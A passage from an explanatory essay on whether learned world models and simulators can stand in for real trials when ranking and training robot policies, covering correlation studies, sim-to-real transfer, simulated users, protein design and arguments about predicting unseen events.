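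Even the best of these correlations is well below 0.88. Part of the shortfall may come from noise in the real scores. The real success rates probably come from robot trials that OpenVLA's developers published earlier, which tested the same three policies on 17 such tasks, with ten trials per policy and task. With ten trials, the standard error is 16 percentage points if the true success rate is 50%. A robot set-up in another laboratory, at another time, is also harder to match than one the researchers can photograph themselves.

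### What the simulated scores were compared with

*Persistent Robot World Models* and *ProWorld*, both described earlier, provide much less evidence because they compared only three policies each. Ranking three policies at random gives the right order one time in six, and three unrelated pairs of scores have a correlation of 0.95 or more about one time in ten. The standard confidence interval for the correlation can't be computed from three pairs, because its formula divides by N − 3, which is zero here. *ProWorld* tested its three policies on four tasks, which adds pairs of scores but also introduces differences in task difficulty.

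*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces WMBench, a large benchmark for this purpose, and a world model for evaluating policies. The paper defines its goal as a correlation between simulated and real success rates. The direct test covered four tasks, including folding a paper box and tipping fries out of a takeaway container. Success rates in the GigaWorld-1 model were closer to the real robot's than success rates in several models from a public contest. Four tasks are enough to show a large bias but too few to establish a ranking.

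| Study | Policies and tasks | Source of the "real" score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 18 policies | 20 robot trials per policy | correlation 0.88 |
| Jain and colleagues | 2 policies, 5 tasks | 20 robot trials per task, replayed in the model | correlation 0.86 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | 3 policies, 17 tasks | probably published robot trials | correlation 0.49 to 0.62 at 10 passes |
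| Ma and colleagues | 4 tasks | robot trials | closer to real rates than contest models |
| *Persistent Robot World Models* | 3 policies | 5 robot trials per policy and task | followed real differences better than an earlier model |
| *ProWorld* | 3 policies, 4 tasks | real success rates | correlation 0.95 |
| *PrimeSim* | 8 policies | another simulator, LIBERO | one model within 7 points, the other up to 18 points off |

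*PrimeSim*'s comparison with LIBERO can include enough trials to make the effect of chance negligible, because LIBERO is a simulator. But LIBERO has its own reality gap, so agreement with it shows only that one program can reproduce another's results.

### Scores that are too high and scores that are too low

World models can make tasks too easy. *Persistent Robot World Models* found this in its own model, and Ma and colleagues found that the contest models often overestimated success. The generated runs looked plausible even when the policy's actions were poor.

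If a world model turns the same share of every policy's failures into successes, it mostly makes selection slower. For example, if that share is 80%, policies that succeed in 70% and 50% of real trials score 94% and 90% in the model. The order is right, but detecting the difference reliably takes about 350 simulated runs of each policy, compared with about 45 if the scores were accurate. Simulated runs take little enough time and compute for this to be tolerable.

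A world model can rank two policies in the wrong order if it is too optimistic about only some kinds of failure. Suppose one policy succeeds in 70% of real trials and fails by dropping the mug, which the model predicts correctly. Another succeeds in 50% and fails by narrowly missing the handle, but the model shows half of those misses as successful grasps. The second policy then scores 75% in the model and ranks above the first. This is a realistic risk, because Yin and colleagues found that models trained on human-collected data tend to predict success when the real attempt would fail.

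Jain and colleagues found the opposite bias in their tests. Before fine-tuning, both WEAVER and Ctrl-World underestimated success. Pouring beans was especially difficult, probably because the public recordings contain little pouring. Some runs lasted 40 seconds, and in one example Ctrl-World began to predict the towel inaccurately after 12 seconds. A precise task has more ways to fail than to succeed, so a prediction error mid-run is more likely to turn a success into a failure than the reverse.

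Replaying recorded actions probably adds to this pessimism. The actions were chosen for the towel's real position, so if the simulated towel drifts by a few centimetres, the gripper misses it. A policy acting inside the model could see the drift and reach for the towel's new position. The two kinds of score may therefore be biased by different amounts, and the team shouldn't mix them in one ranking.

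Pessimism does the most damage when it falls on the best policies, as it did with one of the video models in *PrimeSim*.

### Why better video does not mean better rankings

Developers usually compare world models by how closely their video resembles real footage, because this needs only recordings, not robot trials. But in several of these studies, the model with the best video was not the best at ranking policies.

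In Scardecchia and Yang's tests, the new decoder alone reduced the perceptual error in every condition but did not improve the correlation at either number of passes. At two passes, adding latent prediction lowered the error by only another 11%, from 0.198 to 0.177, but raised the correlation from 0.15 to 0.67. The model with inverse dynamics had the best images at two passes but a lower correlation than the model with latent prediction, although the difference in correlation could be due to chance.

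Jain and colleagues found something similar before fine-tuning. WEAVER's images of the five tasks were clearly closer to real ones than Ctrl-World's, yet the two models' correlations with real trials were almost equal. WEAVER had the lower MMRV, so its better images may have come with somewhat better rankings. Fine-tuning improved both the images and the agreement with real trials.

How accurate a world model appears depends partly on which clips researchers measure. Yin and colleagues trained one model on six hours of human demonstrations and another on six hours of robot play. The two were about equally accurate on clips of successful runs, with perceptual errors of 0.084 and 0.082. On missed grasps, the robot-play model had a clearly lower error, 0.066 against 0.080. A benchmark made of successful runs would not have shown this difference. But better accuracy on missed grasps did not ensure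 better policy evaluation. A third model, trained on six hours of people playing freely with the objects, predicted missed grasps better than the demonstration model but was the worst of the three at evaluating policies.

The length of the clips matters too. Ma and colleagues compared five general-purpose models on a standard measure of image realism. SVD, an older video model, scored best over the first 8 seconds of a 40-second run and worst over the last 8. A 30-second robot task ends long after SVD's images have become too distorted to show whether the robot has grasped an object.

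A realistic video may also show the wrong actions. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the arm in the generated video followed the recorded arm (higher is better). A small video model that received no actions scored 0.16. Feeding it the actions through its attention layers, a common method, barely changed the score. Drawing the planned arm movements as images and adding these to the model's input raised the score to 0.35.

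Scardecchia and Yang checked for the same fault by giving three of their models the actions from a different recording. On familiar scenes, the pixel error rose by 62 to 77%, showing that the models were responding to actions. On unfamiliar robot set-ups, with actions from another attempt at the same task, it rose by only 20 to 23%. Attempts at the same task look more alike, which probably explains some of the difference. But to rank competing policies, a model has to distinguish between their attempts at the same task.

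Ma and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about image quality. They chained 324,000 short generated clips from contest entries into complete runs and had people score each run from 0 to 3. Across the entries, measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with this score.

However, the score partly measures video quality, since a run gets 2 points if it predicts the right outcome and 1 more if it looks right. A model that guesses outcomes by flipping a coin but always produces clean video averages 2.0. A model that predicts 90% of outcomes correctly but always produces flawed video averages 1.8. The second model is far more useful for selection but scores lower. A strong correlation between visual fidelity and this score is therefore weak evidence that good video leads to good rankings.

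Entries with a steadier background tended to score worse (a correlation of −0.45). Ma and colleagues point out that a model can get a perfect steadiness score by producing a still image that doesn't respond to the robot. A team that chose its world model by this measure would favor a simulator in which no policy has any effect.

The paper's claim that GigaWorld-1 improves "evaluator-alignment metrics" by 14.9% also concerns video, not how closely simulated success rates match real ones. The figure compares GigaWorld-1's average on six measures, including image quality and aesthetic appeal, with that of the strongest general-purpose video model. One of the six, which compares written descriptions of the generated and real videos, correlated at only 0.11 with the human score.

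Automatic judges introduce another error. Ma and colleagues trained an AI model to give the same 0-to-3 score, and on more than 5,000 videos it matched the human score exactly 88% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was a more modest 0.73, though they call the agreement near-perfect. Even a one-point error can matter, because the difference between a 1 and a 2 is whether the world model predicted the right outcome, which is what the team needs to know.

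## How policies trained in simulation perform outside it

Training a policy in a simulator and then trying it in the real environment is a harder test of the simulator than using it to rank finished policies, because the policy can learn to exploit the simulator's errors during training.

### Noise and randomised physics

Researchers in the 1990s had trouble transferring evolved robot controllers from hand-written simulators to real robots. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey simulated the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot with infrared and light sensors, using parameters measured on a real one. They evolved controllers in simulations with no noise, with about as much noise as the real sensors produced, and with twice as much. Controllers transferred best when the noise was realistic. Those evolved without noise relied on exact sensor readings, and those evolved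 with too much noise relied on the extra randomness.

Nick Jakobi argued that a simulator could be crude if the right parts of it varied at random. His minimal simulations modelled only the features a robot needed for its task and varied everything else at random from trial to trial. A controller that relied on one of the random features scored well in some trials and badly in others, so selection removed it. The modelled features also varied a little, which favoured controllers that tolerated small modelling errors. Controllers evolved this way worked on several real robots, including a sixteen-motor robot whose movements were very hard to simulate accurately.

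Domain randomisation applies the same idea to modern reinforcement learning. Let ξ stand for one setting of the simulator's friction, masses, lighting and so on. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

average of J_ξ(π) over many random settings ξ

Randomising a simulator trains a policy on many variants, in the hope that the real world will resemble one more. Suppose a mug's glaze is equally likely to be slippery, ordinary or rough. A light grip succeeds 40%, 95% and 70% of the time respectively, and a firm grip succeeds 80% of the time on all three. Training with only ordinary glaze selects the light grip. Training with all three selects the firm grip, because it averages 80% against the light grip's 68%. The firm grip's success rate is 40 points higher than the light grip's if the real mug is slippery, but 15 points lower if it is ordinary. Randomisation also can't vary what the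 simulator leaves out. For example, varying friction won't prepare the policy for sloshing coffee if every simulated mug is empty.

OpenAI's robot hand, which manipulated a Rubik's cube in 2019, is the best-known example of a policy trained in simulation and used outside it. A conventional algorithm worked out which faces to turn, and a learned policy controlled the hand as it turned them. The policy had trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years in simulation. Training began with fixed values for properties such as the cube's size and the fingers' friction. Whenever the policy performed well at the edge of the current range for a property, the program widened that range.

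OpenAI gave its best policy ten attempts at a sequence of 43 Rubik's Cube moves on a physical robot hand, as many moves as the hardest scrambles require. The policy finished the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. It averaged about 27 moves, compared with about 2 for a policy trained with randomization ranges that the researchers had set manually, although the best policy had also trained for much longer. Two successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 6% to 51%. If every move were equally reliable, a 20% chance of completing all 43 would imply about 96% reliability per move. Sensors inside the cube also helped by reporting the angles of its faces.

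In 2023 Swift, a drone-racing policy from the University of Zurich that was trained in simulation, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Before the races, its developers used data from about 50 seconds of real flight to correct the simulator's errors.

By 2026, robotics groups had well-established methods for training policies in simulation and moving them to robots, but surfaces and contacts that were modeled inaccurately in the simulator still caused failures. *Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues) shows policies trained in simulation failing on real robots at four tasks: inserting a peg, screwing a leg into a table, walking over memory foam, and walking over a Teflon-covered slope.

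### Correcting the physics and keeping the score

Levy and colleagues' remedy, presented at the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, is to train a world model on data from a hand-written simulator, then use 15 to 30 minutes of robot data to correct the part most likely to be wrong.

For the peg and table-leg tasks, Levy and colleagues generated 100,000 simulated runs by mixing an expert policy with weaker versions of itself and random disturbances. They used these runs to train a world model made up of an encoder, a model of how the latent state changes, and models of reward and value. To choose an action on the real robot, a planner sampled many action sequences, predicted the return of each, and combined them, giving more weight to those with higher predicted returns. After each batch of real attempts, they retrained only the model of how the latent state changes.

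Retraining changes only how the model predicts the effects of actions. It leaves the reward and value estimates unchanged because they need only rank states correctly. A peg halfway into its hole should outrank a peg on the floor even if the simulated friction was wrong. The effects of actions depend much more on friction, but every real attempt gives direct evidence about them. On the Teflon slope, retraining reduced the model's prediction error on a new run from 0.076 to 0.019, and the model began to predict that the robot's foot would slip.

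The method typically scored about twice as high as any alternative on the four real tasks. On the two robot-arm tasks, the alternatives included policies trained on 100 human demonstrations. When Levy and colleagues also retrained the encoder on real data, the robot failed every time, because the reward and value models then received latent states unlike those they were trained on.

Further tests, run in simulation, show how much the method depends on varied data.

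| Data for the world model | Peg insertion | Table leg |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 runs | 90% | 85% |
| Half as many | 72% | 61% |
| A tenth as many | 6% | 2% |
| Expert runs only, same total amount | 10% | 5% |

The planner evaluates many bad action sequences at every step, so a model trained only on expert runs has the same weakness as the taxi network trained only on shortest routes. Here that weakness lowers performance by 80 percentage points.

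Leaving the value model unchanged also has a drawback. Robot data correct the simulator's physics but not its value estimates, and Levy and colleagues note that progress can stall once the value model no longer distinguishes good real runs from better ones.

### Training on imagined robot data

Jain and colleagues also used WEAVER, the world model they had tested for ranking policies, to improve a policy. The policy, π0.5, proposed several action sequences from a given starting observation, and WEAVER simulated each one. The researchers then used learned reward and value models to estimate each sequence's advantage, or how much better it would turn out than the policy's usual behaviour. If the best sequence had a large enough advantage, they added it to a training set for the policy to imitate. They collected 1,000 of these sequences per task, each about two and a half seconds long.

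On five real tasks, the new policy's reported success rate was 38% higher than the original's, though the paper does not specify whether this means percentage points. Real segments filtered in the same way gave results only 4% better on average than the simulated ones. A mixture of real and simulated segments did 11% better than real segments alone, but it contained twice as many segments, so some of its advantage may come from quantity.

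In the task of pouring coffee beans, a policy trained on 5,000 simulated segments outperformed one trained on 1,000 real segments. But Jain and colleagues also trained the policy on the larger set for longer and with a peak learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison doesn't show whether more simulated data would help without those changes.

WEAVER had already learned from 250 real runs of π0.5 on the same five tasks before the final stage, so the paper's description of the improvement as requiring no real-world interaction is true only of that stage. The world model is better understood as a way to get more out of those runs, by predicting what would have happened if the robot had moved differently.

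The search was also mild, because WEAVER chose among actions that the original policy had proposed, over a few seconds. The policy therefore had little chance to reach situations where the model was badly wrong. WEAVER can also make this kind of choice while the robot is working, by simulating four proposals in about 1.25 seconds and having the robot carry out the best one. This raised the average success rate by about 14%. The scoring was less reliable than the physics in at least one respect, because the reward labels sometimes missed small differences in where the robot had put a marker.

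In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, people demonstrate the task by controlling a simulated robot inside the world model. Policies then learn to imitate these demonstrations, without any search of the model. The table gives average task scores for policies trained on 100 demonstrations from either the world model or the real world.

| Policy | Demonstrations in the world model | Demonstrations on the robot |
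|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

With ten real trials per task and data source, the first two differences are too small to interpret, but the 16-point difference for π0.5 may be real. A person who sees the simulated mug do something impossible can start again, whereas a reward-seeking policy would repeat the action that caused it if it earned reward. The results therefore show that the model's images and movements are realistic enough to learn from, but they don't show that a policy can safely optimise against them.

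The simulator also saves less robot time than it seems to. For each real task, one person spent around six hours recording the roughly 600 episodes of play needed to train the world model. Recording 100 demonstrations directly would probably have taken less time. The simulator becomes worthwhile when people reuse it for many more demonstrations or have no access to the robot.

### Seven world models, tested in another simulator

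In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic comparison of world models as training environments. They adapted seven world models to two tasks, pressing a bell and adjusting a bottle, using 3,000 recorded runs. A version of π0.5 first learned each task by imitation, then trained by reinforcement learning inside each world model, with three different ways of calculating the reward. All 42 combinations of world model, task and reward method produced policies that beat the one trained only by imitation.

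Jin and colleagues tested these policies in RoboTwin 2.0, a hand-written simulator that had also supplied the recorded runs. The results therefore show how well a learned world model can replace a hand-written simulator, but not how well either can replace a real robot. The table gives success rates in RoboTwin, using a reward model trained on the recorded runs.

| Where the policy practised | Click Bell | Adjust Bottle |
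|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (imitation only) | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Least successful world model | 52.5% | 56.3% |
| Most successful world model | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| RoboTwin itself | 87.3% | 78.9% |

The best world models captured about 72% of the possible improvement on the bell task and 66% on the bottle task. Part of the shortfall comes from differences in the reward, not from bad predictions about the robot. Policies trained in RoboTwin received an exact reward calculated from the objects' true positions, while policies trained in the world models received theirs from a program that judged generated images.

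These gains are probably somewhat too large because of the optimiser's curse. Jin and colleagues saved several versions of each policy during training, tested them all on the same episodes, and reported the best score from those tests. They also trained each policy only once, so a gain of one point, like that of the least successful model on the bottle task, means little, but a gain of 31 points on the bell is very unlikely to be luck.

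The choice of world model mattered more than the choice of reward. WoVR produced the best policy for the bell under all three rewards, and Ctrl-World did so for the bottle. This suggests that a good world model's lead doesn't depend on one particular reward.

A small pilot tested the policies on a real robot lifting a bottle, with partial credit for reaching and grasping it. Over ten trials each, the imitation-only policy averaged 10% progress, the one trained in WoVR 25%, and the one trained in Ctrl-World 30%. The simulated results would suggest this order for a similar task, but with so few trials it could easily change.

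Jin and colleagues also used six video models to generate training data for two other real tasks, pouring water and wiping a table. In 8 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the resulting policy failed all ten trials. Results in simulation predicted these outcomes poorly. Policies trained on data from TesserAct had the highest success rate of the six in the LIBERO simulator, 34%, but never succeeded on the robot. One likely reason is that these models generated video from a written instruction, and a separate network had to infer the actions that would produce it. WEAVER, by contrast, predicts the results of actions it is given.

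### Simulated websites, search engines and users

Language models can also simulate environments. In systems such as DreamGym and Qwen-AgentWorld, an agent types a command or clicks a link, and a language model writes what the computer would show next. This way, developers don't have to run thousands of copies of a website and reset them after every attempt.

Zhaorun Chen and colleagues introduced DreamGym in the 2025 paper *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*. Its environment model reasons in text about the effect of each action and looks up similar recorded episodes to keep its answers consistent. In environments where ordinary reinforcement learning is practical but resource-intensive, agents trained only in DreamGym performed about as well as agents trained in the real environment. On WebArena, a set of working websites where large-scale training is difficult, DreamGym beat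 every method it was compared with by more than 30%. Agents that trained first in DreamGym and then in the real environment did better still, with far fewer real interactions than usual.

The true environments in these tests were also built for research. WebArena runs its own copies of shops and forums, which don't change their layout or block automated visitors. The results are good evidence that a language model can imitate a website closely enough to train agents, but they don't show how those agents would perform on the live internet.

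ZeroSearch, which Hao Sun and colleagues at Alibaba introduced in 2025, comes closer to a live service. It trains a language-model agent to use a search engine by having a second language model generate the search results. The generated documents become less helpful as training goes on, so the agent learns to cope with poor results, much as Jakobi's controllers learned to cope with noise. When a 7-billion-parameter model generated the documents, the trained agents answered questions about as well as agents trained with a real search engine. They did better when a 14-billion-parameter model generated them.

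ZeroSearch had an advantage over the robot studies because it simulated the environment but not the reward, which came from comparing the agent's final answer with a known correct answer. An agent that learned to exploit invented documents would still have to get the answer right to be rewarded.

Simulated people are harder to check. Developers often use language models to play customers, both to test agents and to train them. *Lost in Simulation* (Preethi Seshadri and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria who played the customer in a standard test of retail agents. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations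 were also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English.

Language models make unrealistic simulated users partly because they are trained to be helpful assistants, which makes them unusually clear and patient in the user's role. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Tarek Naous and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model on the human side of real conversations. When this model replaced an ordinary assistant model as the simulated user, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics problems fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. The lower figure is probably closer to GPT-4o's success rate with real users, although it also comes from a simulation.

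Training an assistant with imperfect simulated users can still make it more helpful to real ones. In *CollabLLM*, Shirley Wu and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to choose replies that would lead to a good result later in a simulated conversation, for example by asking what the user wanted before writing a document. In a test with 201 people, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison system, and people spent 10.4% less time on the task. Asking a sensible question seems to be useful with almost any user, so the assistant could learn this skill without the simulated users being accurate in detail. That accuracy would matter much more for a policy trained to calm angry customers.

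### A million proteins, a hundred tests

Biologists can select proteins in a computer and then make the best ones. In 2023, Ali Madani and colleagues reported doing this with ProGen, a language model trained on 280 million natural protein sequences. They trained it further on about 56,000 lysozymes, enzymes that break down the cell walls of bacteria, and had it generate a million new sequences. They ranked these using ProGen's probabilities and a second network trained to tell natural sequences from artificial ones. They then chose 100 to make, with varying similarity to known proteins.

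In a laboratory test of 90 of the artificial proteins, 66 (73%) worked, compared with 53 (59%) of 90 natural lysozymes. Some failures therefore probably reflect the test conditions rather than bad designs. Madani and colleagues also produced five of the artificial enzymes in living bacteria, and two were about as active as the lysozyme in hen egg white.

ProGen estimates how closely a sequence resembles those that natural selection has already kept, without simulating folding or chemistry. Its score therefore draws on billions of years of real trials, which makes it a good guide to whether a new lysozyme will work at all. It is a much weaker guide to which lysozyme would work best, or to whether a protein could do something that no natural protein does, and the experiment didn't test either.

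### Why some policies transfer

No single study varied all the features that distinguish these cases, so explanations of why some succeeded are tentative. Known physics seems to help a lot. The equations for a flying drone or a walking robot are familiar, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly in numbers such as friction and motor strength, which developers can randomise or measure in a few minutes. Soft objects and prolonged contact are harder because the error may lie in the equations themselves, or in something a camera can't see. In a separate real-robot test by Jin and colleagues, adding touch sensors raised a policy's average success rate at picking up a crisp and wiping a table from 17.5% to 37.5%. A world model that learns only from video also lacks information about touch.

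Dense data can partly make up for unknown physics. ProGen had tens of thousands of working enzymes of the right kind, and WEAVER had 50 real runs of each task. But of the studies here, only Levy and colleagues varied the data while keeping the method fixed, and they found that the variety of the runs mattered as much as their number.

Short tasks give errors less time to build up. A protein design is a single choice, and WEAVER's training segments lasted a few seconds. In the longer Rubik's cube task, the policy was 96% reliable per move but completed the full sequence only one time in five.

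The cases also differ in how much a failure matters. A biologist who needs one working enzyme can make do with a poor simulator. Even if only 1% of the selected designs worked, testing 100 of them in the laboratory would give a 63% chance of finding at least one that did. The grasping team needs a policy that works nearly every time in every kitchen. If only 73% of the policies selected in simulation met that standard, the team would have a 27% chance of shipping a bad one.

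## The argument that future events cannot be sampled before they occur

The grasping team wants a policy that works in every kitchen, including kitchens that nobody has built yet, with mugs that nobody has made. Some critics conclude that no simulator can do the whole job, however good it becomes. Their argument runs like this:

1. A simulator's predictions come from data that already exist and from its developers' assumptions.
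2. Events that haven't happened yet have left no data.
3. Without data from an event, nobody can rely on a simulator's prediction of how it will go.
4. So selection in a simulator can't replace selection by events as they happen.

The first two premises are true. Whether the third is true depends on what counts as an event without data.

### Tomorrow's mugs, different mugs and unimagined mugs

If an event is one particular occurrence, such as the grasp the robot will attempt at noon tomorrow, then there is no data on any future event. This is as true of real trials as of simulation. A team that records 100 real grasps on Monday still has to assume that Tuesday's mugs will behave like Monday's. David Hume described this problem in the 18th century, and it applies to all learning from experience. It is a reason to keep scoring the policy after launch, since the working robot keeps producing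 true scores, but not a reason to prefer Monday's real trials to a good simulator.

The argument is stronger if the future may follow a different distribution from the data. Suppose a grip succeeds on 90% of ordinary mugs and 40% of slick ones, and slick mugs make up 5% of the recordings. Its average success rate is 87.5%. If slick mugs come into fashion and make up half of all mugs, the average falls to 65%. A simulator with both success rates right can predict that fall once the team knows the new proportions, by giving each kind of case a weight:

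weight = share of such cases in future / share in the recordings

The weight for slick mugs is 10. If the recordings contain no slick mugs, the formula divides by zero and the team has nothing to reweight. Real trials on the old mix of mugs would have the same problem.

Some philosophers and biologists go further and claim that nobody can even list certain future possibilities. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences it and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He accepted that social scientists can still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

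In 2012, Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman made a similar claim about evolution. A physicist usually starts by specifying every state a system could be in. They argue that a biologist can't do this, because evolution keeps creating new functions. For example, they say the swim bladder, which helps a fish control its depth, evolved from the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in one. They doubt that anyone could have listed this way of life beforehand, just as nobody can list every use of a screwdriver.

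A simulator doesn't need such a list, though. A physics program can produce arrangements of fingers and mugs that its programmers never thought of, and the evolved controllers described earlier often surprised the people who ran them. But a program can't produce anything that depends on a quantity it doesn't track. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, probably relied on electrical effects that digital simulators leave out. An event nobody imagined is therefore a problem for a simulator when the event involves something outside the simulator's variables, and the team can't check for that in advance.

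### What a million simulated years can add

Information theory gives the argument a precise core. Let W be an unknown fact about the world, D the data together with anything the developers already knew, and S the output of simulated runs. The program that produces S uses D and some random numbers, but has no other access to W. The data-processing inequality says that in this case

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; D)

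Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. The information that D and S together give about W splits up in two ways:

I(W; D) + I(W; S | D) = I(W; S) + I(W; D | S)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already has". The term I(W; S | D) is zero, because someone who already has D could produce S by running the program. The last term can't be negative. So I(W; S) can't be larger than I(W; D).

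Suppose the team's mugs come from a factory that has used the same glaze for 20 years, and W is the yearly chance p that the glaze changes. If p is the same every year and the years are independent, the probability of 20 years without a change is (1 − p)²⁰. This is 5% when p is about 14%, so at 95% confidence the record rules out only values of p above about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 years without a change.

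Now the team simulates a million years. A world model fitted to the 20 recorded years may never produce a change, which would give the team an estimate of zero. If a developer instead sets the chance at 5% by hand, the runs will contain about 50,000 changes, and the team will get the same 5% back. Neither simulation changes the 14% limit. That limit also assumes that the years are alike, so if a new owner buys the factory, the old record may give no limit at all.

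The team may not need a better estimate of p. Suppose a light grip succeeds 90% of the time on the present glaze and never on a new one, while a firm grip succeeds 70% of the time on both. The light grip has the higher expected success rate for the coming year if p is below 22%. The record already rules out anything above 14%, so the team can choose the light grip without knowing p. If the firm grip succeeded 85% of the time, the light grip would be better only if p were below about 6%, and the team would need a better estimate.

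The team can also study the effects of an event without knowing when it will happen. For example, it can buy mugs with 50 other glazes today and let the robot try them. People can stage many future events now, and each staged event adds real data to D.

### Why Go and gravity escape

The data-processing inequality doesn't account for the computation needed to use information, so it leaves out much of what simulation is good for. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, so in the inequality's sense, a program that plays against itself gains no information about Go beyond the rules. But nobody could find the best move just by reading the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone and used computation to build skill through simulated games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that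 had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

The same happens whenever people know the rules of an environment but not their consequences. Sutton's Dyna, for example, improved in its maze by working out what its few real steps implied. A robotics team with correct equations for a hand and a mug could discover grips that no one has tried, even though those grips lie in the future.

Stable laws also apply to cases that nobody has observed. No spacecraft had visited Neptune before Voyager 2 flew past it in 1989, but navigators could plan the flight because gravity works the same way there. Extrapolation can also fail, since Newton's laws made excellent predictions for two centuries but would have been wrong about a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. One of the few warnings was a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit.

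A learned model adds another risk because its developers may not know whether it has learned an underlying law. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits made almost perfect predictions without learning anything resembling Newton's law of gravitation. Developers can find out how well such a model predicts a new kind of event only by leaving some events out of its training and testing it on them.

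### Tests on events that the model has not seen

Machine-learning researchers usually hide a random sample of their data from the model and score it on that sample. This doesn't test how the model handles change over time, because the hidden and visible data come from the same years and share whatever was peculiar to them. Splitting the data by date is a stricter test, in which researchers train the model on records up to a certain day and score it on what happened afterwards.

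Splitting data by date can still leak future information to a language model, since an article written after an event may end up in the training data or the search results. ForecastBench, which Ezra Karger and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using questions whose answers nobody knows yet and scoring the forecasts once the answers are known. In its first results, expert human forecasters did better than the best language model. Those models are long out of date, but the method is still good, and it shows that developers can measure how well a system predicts the future without future data. The score is an average over the events that occurred during the test, so a system could do well for three years and then fail when a pandemic begins.

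Weather forecasting offers the best tests of such failures, because decades of records let researchers choose exactly what to leave out of a model's training data. In one of several such studies cited by Hassanzadeh and colleagues, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and others in 2025 trained versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015. They trained one version on all the data and another on data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

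The two versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong cyclones could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately. It had not learned from weak storms how strong ones develop. A team that looked only at average accuracy would have judged the two versions about equally good.

Other versions were trained without the strong cyclones of just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, so they had learned something from storms elsewhere. A second study by Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in the April 2024 Dubai floods, when a storm brought twice as much rain as any in the region's training data. GraphCast predicted it eight days ahead. The researchers concluded that GraphCast had learned from comparable storms in other parts of the world, and found no evidence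 that it had extrapolated from weaker ones.

These results make the third premise more precise. A model can handle an event that is new to a place if its training data include something similar from elsewhere, but it may fail if the event is stronger than anything in the data. A grasping model might handle a wet mug in an unfamiliar kitchen because its training data include wet mugs in other kitchens. Those data would help much less with a mug twice as heavy as any in the recordings.

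Built-in physics seems to help models predict extreme weather. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that the main physics-based model of the European weather centre, ECMWF, still beat leading AI models on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The AI models tended to underestimate how often records would be broken and by how much. Equations for moving air apply to record storms as well as ordinary ones, whereas a network fitted to past weather has few training examples near the record and none beyond it.

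An average can also hide errors on kinds of events that are rare but not especially strong. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather on cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but worse than them for cyclones that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

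Newer models have improved. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two versions built for operational use improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by more near cyclones than over the globe as a whole, so extreme weather is not a permanent weakness of learned models. But this test is easier than forecasting the strongest cyclones after training only on weak ones, because the training records contain many storms similar to those tested.

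Researchers can also use a weather model to generate storms that have never happened. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used the model's gradients to find small changes to its starting conditions that would give it a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The resulting storm made the same turn and had a central pressure more than 20 hPa below Sandy's, which would make it considerably more intense. The method produced similar results for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

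An emergency planner can use such a storm to check evacuation routes without knowing how likely it is. The data-processing inequality still applies, because the storm follows from the weather model and the records used to build it. Searching for starting conditions that lead to a chosen outcome also risks model exploitation, where the search finds a flaw in the weather model instead of a real possibility. This may have happened when Vonich and Hakim adjusted GraphCast's inputs. Planners would have better reason to believe the storm is possible if a physics-based model produced it from the same starting conditions.

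### Lee's case that data must come first

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, makes a practical version of the argument in *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*. The essay probably dates from late December 2023, because it refers to an article from the previous week about crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis. That article was probably *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers* (2023), which reported on Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), a Waymo study that came out on 20 December.

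Lee was answering a reader, Isaac King, who had argued that the physical world follows simple rules, as chess does, so an AI system could simulate it and learn from the results. Lee agrees for simple mechanical tasks, such as turning a Rubik's cube. For harder tasks, he thinks simulation cannot replace collecting real data, because simulating them well requires so much of it. He writes that "gathering data is an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation."

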